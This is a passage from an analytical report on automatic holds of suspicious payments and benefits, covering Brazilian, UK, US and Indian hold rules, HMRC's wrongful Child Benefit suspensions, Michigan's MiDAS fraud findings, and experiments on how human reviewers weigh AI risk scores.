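The Pix hold on outgoing payments comes closest to the automatic hold proposed under this approach. It is short and ends by itself, and Zeimarani and colleagues model it as a step that software takes as soon as a payment looks suspicious. The 72-hour block on incoming payments applies after the money has left the victim's account but before the recipient can move it on. It originally covered only individuals' accounts, but Brazil extended it to companies and other organisations in 2026.

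In the UK, the regulation on timing in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) sets conditions for using the extra 72 hours but none for using the normal execution time. It therefore does not prevent software from pausing a payment within the normal time because of a high score. To use the extra time, the bank must establish its grounds for suspicion before the normal time ends and, by the same deadline, tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do.

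During consultation, some firms asked the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), what to do if they are still suspicious of a payment when the permitted delay ends but have found nothing new. The FCA replied in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that delaying a payment does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse it. After an inconclusive delay, a bank can therefore refuse the payment only on grounds that would have justified refusing it without the delay.

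The US rule allows much longer holds for a narrower group. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a brokerage firm hold a transaction or withdrawal when it suspects exploitation of a customer who is 65 or older, or of a younger adult who can't protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must also notify the people authorised on the account and any trusted contact the customer has named, except anyone it suspects of involvement. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

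### Longer holds under discussion

US time limits have tended to grow. Rule 2165 allowed 25 business days when it took effect in 2018 and 55 from 2022. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to approve a maximum of 145 business days, or 29 weeks. A firm could get each of the three extra 30-day periods only if it had followed up with the authority handling the case, received no answer and still believed that someone was exploiting the customer.

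Slow investigations are the main reason for the change. In a 2020 survey of brokerage firms that FINRA cites in its January notice, 53% had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. For matters that took longer, 59% of respondents put the average at 51 to 100 business days. The survey supports a longer limit if the purpose is to let investigators finish. It also suggests that when a hold depends on a backlogged outside agency, the customer may wait for months while nobody examines her case.

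The proposed Rule 2166 would add a shorter hold for customers of any age, to give firms time to reach them away from the scammer's influence. FINRA suggested five business days in January and asked for ten in August. Firms and advocacy groups had wanted more time to investigate and perhaps meet the customer in person, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Chris Iacovella, head of the trade group American Securities Association, argued that firms should be able to act on warning signs without imposing months-long freezes on investors who have done nothing wrong.

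Neither change appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. The SEC's deadline for comments was 30 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, and no decision seems to have followed. Brokerage firms can still hold suspicious transactions for customers of any age if their contracts allow it, and some of those holds already last longer than five business days. The FINRA rules mainly protect firms from breaching certain other FINRA rules when they hold a customer's money.

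Congress has approved a similar power for mutual funds. The Senate passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act unanimously on 18 November 2026, and industry groups then urged the president to sign it (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*). The bill would let funds pause redemptions for 15 business days, and possibly 10 more, for investors who are 65 or older or who have an impairment, according to UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors*.

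### Holds a machine may place

The longer a hold can last, the more these rules require before it starts. Software could place a hold of up to an hour on Pix, or one that ends within the UK's normal execution time, because a score is enough to make a payment suspicious. Rule 2165 requires the firm to form a reasonable belief about the particular customer, which a score alone would not satisfy, and to record the name and title of the person who authorised the hold. A model can therefore raise an alert, but an authorised member of staff must place the hold. FINRA's August proposal would also let specialist fraud-prevention staff place holds, which would speed up the decision but still leave it to a person.

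The UK's extra 72 hours fall in between. The regulations require the bank to have established reasonable grounds but don't say that a person must do it. The FCA expects an objective factual basis, and it treats an unusual payment only as a reason to start asking questions, which may require judgement. A high score based only on an unusual amount would therefore probably not be enough, but a match with an account that other customers have reported for fraud might be, even if software found it. HM Treasury adds that banks cannot use the power to delay whole categories of payments.

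A bank can combine the two kinds of hold. Software pauses the payment for a few hours, and the pause ends unless an analyst finds specific grounds to extend it. Most honest customers then wait only a few hours, and nobody faces a long delay unless a person has examined their case.

### Who pays for the delay

A bank may hold too many payments if customers bear most of the cost of delays. UK banks that use the extra delay must cover any interest and charges that result, such as a credit card late fee. They do not have to compensate customers for wider losses, such as an investment they could not make in time. Suppose a delay costs customers £60 but the bank counts only £4. The bank will then hold £2,000 payments with a fraud probability as low as 0.9%, even though holding is worthwhile only when the probability is between 4.7% and 4.9%.

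Public data do not show whether this is happening. HM Treasury predicted that the UK power would affect a very small share of payments and bring a net benefit of about £115 million over ten years (range £38.5 million to £231 million). In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud this had interrupted. Treasury minister Rachel Blake replied in *Payments* (2026) that the department does not collect such data. FINRA acknowledged that its proposed holds could cause investors to miss opportunities and could disrupt urgent payments, but said it could not estimate the size of these effects.

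## Whether a temporary hold is harmless

The case for automatic holds depends on honest people losing little while they wait. That is plausible when a bank pauses a transfer for half an hour, but less so when an agency stops a benefit that a family depends on every week. In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for almost 24,000 families before asking them anything. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the investigators that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend, so the case shows how holds affect people but provides little evidence of how well machines decide when to impose them.

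### Child Benefit and the flight records

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and with some exceptions they must live in the UK. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. To find such families, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared HMRC's records with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

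HMRC knew that these matches were only a starting point. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The search covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

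In the 2024 pilot, the Home Office looked up a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that claimants had kept working in the UK, and removed another 527, or 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and eventually found 61% of them ineligible. Its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in about half of cases.

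HMRC planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

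The letters also became harder to answer. HMRC's form had 14 questions in the pilot, but in the rollout anyone whose recorded trip was to a country in the European Economic Area received one with 73. The longer form asked for documents such as passports, birth certificates, payslips and letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC had not tested it or shown it to its own customer service specialists. Operational staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed to the new form and the later payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

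Each suspension was reversible, but HMRC imposed them much faster than it could learn how many were mistakes. It opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Families had a month to reply, and only about 2,000 had reached the end of that month by 13 October. Around then, HMRC learned of the problems from a rise in phone calls and from members of Parliament. It still opened 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, about 40% of the total.

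### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

Published counts of the eligible families range from "over 8,000" to 17,000, mainly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Count | Date of figures | Families included |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | January 2026 | Those whose payments HMRC said it had reinstated, a figure it later corrected |
| About 13,700 | End of February 2026 | All those HMRC had confirmed as eligible by then |
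| 8,829 | April 2026 | Those confirmed as eligible through an enquiry, without the payroll cases |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | The 8,829, plus 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after a payroll check |
| About 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | All those confirmed as eligible by then, including after appeals |

The National Audit Office's press release gave the lowest count, saying that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. That count matches the 8,829 and leaves out the 5,327 payroll cases, although those families lost their payments too. The Detail, an investigative news site that helped to expose the problem, included both groups in the figure of 13,700 it gave in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported the highest count. HMRC's chief executive,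 John-Paul Marks, revised it down in March after finding that HMRC had underestimated how many suspensions were correct.

Marks (2026) gave the best current figure, about 14,400, in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. That is about 61% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended. According to the National Audit Office's April figures, 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot.

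Both groups probably contain some mistakes. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and used a simpler payroll check that tended to favour the claimant. Some of the 14,400 may therefore have been ineligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible families who missed the letter or gave up. In the pilot, HMRC originally reported that 933 of the 3,656 claimants were eligible, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The total later rose to 1,411, so nearly 18% of the claimants outside the first count turned out to be eligible.

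The missing payroll check, which critics have blamed for much of the damage, explains only part of it. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 payroll cases at the start, it would still have suspended payments to 18,467 families, of whom at least 8,829 (48%) were eligible. This estimate is rough because HMRC could not completely separate the payroll cases from those in which families had sent evidence, as the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament in January 2026 (Tomlinson (2026), *Child Benefit*). Even so, suspending payments before asking questions would have affected thousands of eligible families with the check in place. The pilot suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants while finding 2,245 ineligible ones.

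### What the wait cost

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, so eligible families eventually got their money. The National Audit Office could not determine their average wait because HMRC had no data on how long it took to restore payments. By mid-November HMRC had completed the enquiries for 76% of the families then known to be eligible, and by the end of December for 93%. Marks's later figures, which also include people who proved their eligibility after that, imply that about 1,600 eligible families were still waiting at the end of the year, about two months or more after their payments stopped.

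At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short. Some families can cover that from savings, while others may miss a bill or borrow at high interest. Receiving the £360 later does not undo either. Claimants also told reporters about the stress of proving where they lived. The Detail describes a family who never boarded their plane because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, and whom HMRC then suspected of emigrating. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout between August and February.

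Few complaints and little compensation are weak evidence that the harm was limited, though HMRC cites both. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. To get compensation, claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and a parent who has just spent weeks gathering documents may not want to start another claim. HMRC's complaint figures also covered all its Child Benefit checks together, so complaints about this one could not be separated out.

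HMRC suspended payments first because it wanted to stop losses immediately. An internal document reported in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* said that suspension would also prompt customers to get in touch. HMRC expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden, and thought this better than asking all 6.9 million to confirm their eligibility regularly. But it could have written to the same 23,794 families and kept paying them while it waited for answers.

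Giving families a month's notice before suspending their payments would have cost little. The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £40 a week, or £170 a month. Paying the roughly 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost about £1.6 million, some of which HMRC could have reclaimed. That is less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. Suspending payments first withheld about £2.5 million a month from the 14,400 families who were entitled to it.

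The savings were lower than HMRC had hoped. It had assumed £128 million for 2025–26 and £366 million over five years, with a return of £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects less than the £350 million or so that the government had published, and HMRC is revising its estimates for the autumn 2026 Budget. Even if the return fell by half, it would exceed the 3:1 that the government usually expects from fraud and error schemes. So the scheme can look like a success on its own measure of money saved, which barely counts the harm to eligible families.

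California made a similar mistake on a far larger scale. In the winter of 2020 to 2021, the state stopped payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims that it suspected of fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of those claims proved legitimate, or about 55%, not far from HMRC's 61%. Unemployment benefit replaces a wage, so losing it for a week is usually much worse than losing a week of Child Benefit.

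### Asking before stopping the money

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with a different process. It now writes to a family before suspending its payments. If the family does not reply within a month, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before it decides. It has also restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail records to the search, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. Families must now send two kinds of evidence instead of four and, since April, can do so online.

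It also grew more slowly. HMRC opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, while a separate team checked how every case was handled. Some claimants received follow-up calls to find out whether they had understood the letters. With so few cases, HMRC could discover a fault before it affected thousands of people.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final ineligible share could be higher, because in the first rollout eligible families tended to get their answers sooner, and at the end of December only 8% of closed cases were ineligible. However, the new process handles people who do not reply differently, so the early results may not be comparable.

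The payroll check will still miss many eligible people. It does not help those who are self-employed or living on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up most of the cases. HMRC is also considering searching a longer period of travel to recover some of the lost savings, which could bring back some of the errors that the five-year search caused. Marks says it would add safeguards, including one to prevent it from opening enquiries about absences that ended before the family claimed.

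Other agencies are adopting similar data checks. In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, began requiring banks to flag accounts where a claimant may have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes a flag as a prompt for further enquiries, not a sign of wrongdoing. HMRC described its travel data similarly before the first rollout. Whether the new checks do less harm than HMRC's will depend largely on whether the department keeps paying people while it enquires.

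### Frozen accounts and secret reasons

Giving a month's notice is much harder for a bank, because a customer who is warned of a freeze can move stolen money within minutes. The bank has to act before it gives notice, and a mistaken freeze can stop an honest customer from paying rent or wages with money unrelated to the suspicious payment.

Laws against money laundering can also prevent the bank from explaining a hold. A UK bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency. To go ahead with a suspicious payment, it needs the agency's consent and may have to wait seven working days for an answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 more. Meanwhile, bank staff commit a crime if they reveal the report in a way that is likely to harm an investigation. This rule is meant to stop a launderer from moving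 other money, destroying records or warning accomplices.

An honest customer then does not know what she needs to explain. Suppose the bank is worried about a £9,000 deposit that came from the sale of her car. She could clear this up with a receipt, but she will not think of sending one if the bank tells her only that it is reviewing her account. Banks also tend to withhold their reasons when they have made no report. If staff gave a clear reason to every customer except those they had reported, a refusal to explain would reveal the report, so it is safer for the bank to give everyone the same vague answer.

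Secrecy therefore makes holds longer and more harmful for the people who could most easily prove their innocence. It also makes it harder for people to correct mistakes, a safeguard that works fairly well elsewhere. A Child Benefit claimant at least knew that HMRC thought she had left the country, and could send evidence that she had not. Secrecy does less damage when the bank can settle the case from its own records, or can ask for the source of each recent large deposit without saying which one looks suspicious.

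### India's new rules on frozen accounts

India has tried to limit the damage by setting rules on what a bank may freeze and for how long. Many cases involve money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly let criminals pass money through their accounts. A shopkeeper can also receive stolen money as an ordinary payment from a customer and lose access to the whole account. Some account holders have gone to court. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2026), gold traders challenged a government instruction to two banks to put the traders' accounts on hold.

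In August 2026 India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, to write a standard procedure for accounts linked to cyber fraud. The court also wanted complaints handled faster and money returned to victims sooner, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court asks RBI to prepare SOP for dealing with mule accounts* (2026). The Reserve Bank published a draft in September and final rules on 27 November. Banks must apply the final rules by 1 July 2027.

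Under the September draft, banks would in most cases have frozen only the disputed sum and left the rest of the customer's money available, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). Suppose the shopkeeper has 200,000 rupees in the bank and a customer pays him 5,000 rupees of stolen money. If the bank freezes the whole account, he cannot pay his suppliers. If it freezes only the 5,000 rupees, he can still use his 200,000, and the bank can return the stolen money to its owner if the fraud is confirmed.

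If the account does belong to a mule, freezing one sum protects victims less well than freezing the whole account. A mule may receive money from ten people in a day, and the bank may know about only one of them when it places the hold. The mule could move the other nine sums before those victims notice. The draft therefore allowed a bank to freeze the whole account as a last resort, in exceptional circumstances.

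The draft would also have let a bank's monitoring systems, including machine learning models, trigger the hold. Mint's *RBI proposes 60-day limit on bank account holds in cyber fraud cases* (2026) says a transaction would have to be worth at least 1,000 rupees and show a sign of fraud, such as being out of proportion to the customer's profile or involving an account already reported. The final rules require more suspicion before a hold but put more pressure on the customer.

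| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank may hold | The disputed sum, or the whole account as a last resort | The disputed sum or the whole account, if highly suspicious |
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to consider the explanation | 10 days | 7 days |
| If the customer does not reply | Bank decides within 30 days of the hold | Bank continues the hold and reports the case to the police |
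| If no authority orders the hold to continue within 30 days of a police referral | Bank lifts it on day 31 | Bank lifts it on day 31 only if its own further checks satisfy it |
| Overall limit without an official order | 60 days | Hold can continue while the bank is not satisfied |

The final rules help a customer who can explain a payment quickly. If she replies on the first day, the bank must review her explanation within a week. A customer who takes all seven days to reply and fails to convince the bank could wait about 45 days, even if the police do nothing and the bank's further checks find no problem. Mint's *RBI issues new rules for banks to freeze suspicious accounts* (2026) notes that a bank that is still dissatisfied can then continue the hold. The draft rules would have required the bank to release the money after 60 days unless an authority ordered otherwise, so the final version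 removes the protection that mattered most to customers whose cases stay unresolved.

Seven days is also a short time for someone who is ill, travelling or waiting for another business to send an invoice. If she misses the deadline, the police become involved even though the bank has learned nothing new about her. In the draft, if a customer didn't reply, the bank made a decision, which could have been in her favour.

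Both versions require the bank to tell the customer why it placed the hold, how she can get it lifted and whom to contact. Banks must also still report suspicious transactions to India's financial intelligence unit (Panda, 2026, *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts*). The two duties are compatible if the bank can identify the payment it is questioning without revealing whether it has filed a report. A professional mule will probably guess that it has, but he may learn little more from the explanation than from the hold itself.

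### What makes a hold harmful

Much of the harm from HMRC's suspensions came from leaving families to get them lifted. Payments stopped immediately and resumed only after claimants had found the right documents and HMRC had read them. When HMRC finally checked the payroll records it had held all along, it restored 5,327 payments without waiting for evidence from the families. An agency should search its existing records before it stops a payment, and should keep paying if it cannot finish the search in time.

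For benefits, advance notice is probably the most valuable safeguard. It spares eligible people who reply in time from any interruption, and it costs little because an ineligible claimant can take only a few more weeks of payment. A bank cannot rely on notice, since a thief could empty the account before the hold began. It can do more to limit harm by freezing only the disputed sum and keeping the hold short. Short holds also make the other safeguards less important, because a customer can usually put up with an unexplained hold of 20 minutes, while one of 20 days may make her miss her rent.

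The evidence does not show how much each feature contributes. HMRC changed the notice period, the forms, the checks and the number of cases at once, so even a large improvement would not show which change caused it. HMRC could test some of these changes separately, for example by randomly giving some claimants two weeks' notice and others four. Similarly, among cases where the risk to victims is similar, a bank could randomly hold only the disputed sum in some and the whole account in others.

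The most useful basic figure would be how long honest people wait, both on average and in the slowest tenth of cases. HMRC could not calculate even the average. Varier's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* reports that Indian banks will have to record when and why each hold starts and ends. If the Reserve Bank published those figures separately for customers who turned out to be honest, they would show whether its deadlines work. The dates would not show who missed a bill or had to borrow, so banks and agencies would also need to ask a sample of the people they had cleared.

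Evaluators would also need to contact some claimants who never replied. When a claimant doesn't reply, HMRC ends the benefit and counts the case as ineligible, so an eligible parent who gives up makes the scheme look more successful. Phoning 200 randomly chosen non-responders would give a first estimate of how often this happens, although the families who are hardest to reach may have lost the most.

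## Whether reviewers correct the score or follow it

Reviewing a held payment protects an honest customer only if the analyst is willing to disagree with the software that stopped it. Some of the best-known evidence on whether reviewers do this comes from Michigan, where the state unemployment agency re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings that its computer had made alone or with an investigator.

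### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud and impose penalties. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes people who lost wages, cars and homes after false accusations. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

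The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the program's findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then reviewed cases in which staff had some involvement, and by May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 it had checked, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published its final count, which covers the fraud penalties that people had not appealed, that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

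| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

*UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) reports a total of 43,928 reversals. Carr gives the system's error rate as 93%, but that figure covers only the first batch.

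The figures cannot establish whether investigators caused the apparent halving of the error rate. The agency referred only some cases to investigators, and nothing suggests that it chose them at random. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out every accusation that an investigator dropped. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong, with or without an investigator, and investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people and penalised the other 12, which would be a substantial correction. But if investigators received stronger cases, they may have cleared hardly anyone.

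Staff also repeated one of the computer's worst mistakes. In 72% of the reversals up to May 2017, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the eight in which she claimed benefits. An investigator who applied the same rule would confirm the accusation no matter how carefully she read the file. The staff who suspended Child Benefit for HMRC had a similar problem because they worked from incomplete travel records.

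The US Department of Labor later disallowed wage averaging. Reasons other than wage averaging account for only about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the findings reviewed by May. In about 1,000 of those cases, the agency changed its decision after contacting the claimant and learning something new. Some of the wage-averaging reversals may have been too generous, because employers often did not supply weekly figures, and the agency dropped the case when they didn't.

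A fraud finding can be wrong even if there was an overpayment, because fraud also requires an intention to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the final reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The agency's account is hard to reconcile with the wage-averaging cases, because averaged wages cannot prove an overpayment or an intention to cheat.

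### Security analysts and planted errors

An experiment can avoid these problems by deliberately giving some reviewers wrong advice and comparing them with reviewers who see the same cases without it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports such a trial with 167 professional security analysts, whose work resembles fraud review. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money).

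Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, another saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent, and a control group saw no sign of AI. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono planted two in each queue by giving one harmless email a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email a "harmless" verdict.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct answers, analysts who saw the verdict | Correct answers, control group |
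|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

False "harmless" verdicts from the agent badly misled the analysts, but false "malicious" verdicts had much less effect. Bono concludes that the analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They also spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did.

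This is mildly encouraging for holds, because a held payment resembles an email with a "malicious" verdict. However, each analyst saw only one harmless email with that verdict, and each group had only about 55 analysts. The true effect could plausibly range from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. Even the control group wrongly judged nearly half of these emails malicious. The scoring may have encouraged suspicion, since analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. Many fraud teams probably have similar incentives.

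In two recent studies, money-laundering analysts judged how useful AI-written text was, but the results don't show how often they caught the AI's mistakes. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts spent a month using a system that finds money mules and said that its AI-written summaries made alerts easier to assess. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI drafts of suspicious activity reports as 70% complete and put the time saved at 61%. A fluent summary could also make a mistake harder to notice. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it found that analysts who look for crimes by the same offender often checked AI suggestions against their traditional methods.

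### Harsh and biased advice

People may be less likely to question a harsh decision when it comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and told them that either a person or an AI system had given the mark. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports the results for more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers corrected lenient marks about equally often in both cases. They were less likely to correct harsh marks attributed to the AI, which increased the study's measure of unfairness by 22%. Younger teachers and those confident with technology challenged these harsh marks least.

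Analysts might treat a hold with similar respect, since it is also a harsh decision. This is a guess, because an analyst who releases a fraudulent payment can lose someone's savings, while a teacher risks very little by raising a mark.

A biased model can also change reviewers' decisions even when they don't follow it very often. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI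 advice which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

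The generic model still affected who was chosen. Participants favoured women without AI, lost this preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. A small influence in the same direction on every decision can change the result for a whole group, even when reviewers often disagree with the model. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers have removed a model's bias.

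Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. They also cite research, including work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, on selective adherence, which means relying on a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes. A reviewer who does this will tend to correct the machine's errors only when they go against her own prejudices.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found a large difference of this kind. In March 2019 they asked online workers to predict either whether defendants would break their bail conditions (1,156 people) or whether borrowers would default (732 people). Each person read 40 short profiles and chose a probability for each, in steps of 10%. Let x be a person's prediction after seeing the risk score, b the average prediction for the same case among people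 who did not see it, and r the score itself. The researchers measured:

**influence of the score = (x − b) / (r − b)**

The score's influence is 0 if a person ignores the score and 1 if she copies it. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, they moved halfway towards it for Black defendants (an influence of 0.50) but much less for white defendants (0.12).

### Too little reliance as well as too much

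Following a score is a mistake only when the score is wrong. Green and Chen rated each prediction with a formula that rewards both accuracy and honest uncertainty:

**1 − (prediction − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not, so a prediction of 50% always earns 0.75. These were the average ratings:

| Condition | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
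| People who saw the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the score and learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the score helped, but people who could adjust it still did worse than the score alone. Groups that matched the score more often tended to do better. Participants also could not tell when to trust it. The researchers tested five ways of presenting the score in each of the two tasks. In nine of the ten combinations, people did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

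These participants had almost no chance to add anything useful, because the profiles contained the same facts the score used, plus race and gender in the bail task. Like analysts who cannot phone the customer, they had no way to find out more.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, though both drew on much of the same evidence.

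A fraud analyst could make the second mistake too. Suppose a score puts the chance of fraud at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, partly because the recipient is new. The analyst also notices the new recipient and knows that this multiplies the odds of fraud by four. If she multiplies the score's odds by four, she counts the new recipient twice and gets 4 to 9, or about 31%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone similarly found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although combining them tended to help on tasks where people alone did better than the AI.

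In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Bank analysts who see a score of 0.98 might therefore do less checking on the payments where a mistake would be hardest to spot.

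Working analysts may do better than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, which fits the finding that Allegheny's hotline workers caught some wrong scores. But a count of 13 studies is a crude summary, and Bono's analysts missed malicious emails despite their expertise.

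### How a hold could sway the analyst

None of these experiments involved a payment that software had already stopped, so the effect of a hold on the reviewer is inferred from similar situations. The reviewer of a held payment starts with a case already marked as suspect. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested how such a starting point affects people's judgement.

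In one experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group saw the system's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group judged first. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

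When the screen showed a wrong AI assessment and people had to confirm or change it, only 25 of the 150 accepted it. But only 58 chose the right answer, and the other 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice seems to have left many people unsure rather than convinced. An analyst who is unsure about a held payment may have the same effect as one who agrees with the software, because the payment stays held until she releases it.

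In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine clearer cases, and the AI was wrong in three. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong assessment put guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among people who had not. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment but appeared even though the right answer was fairly obvious.

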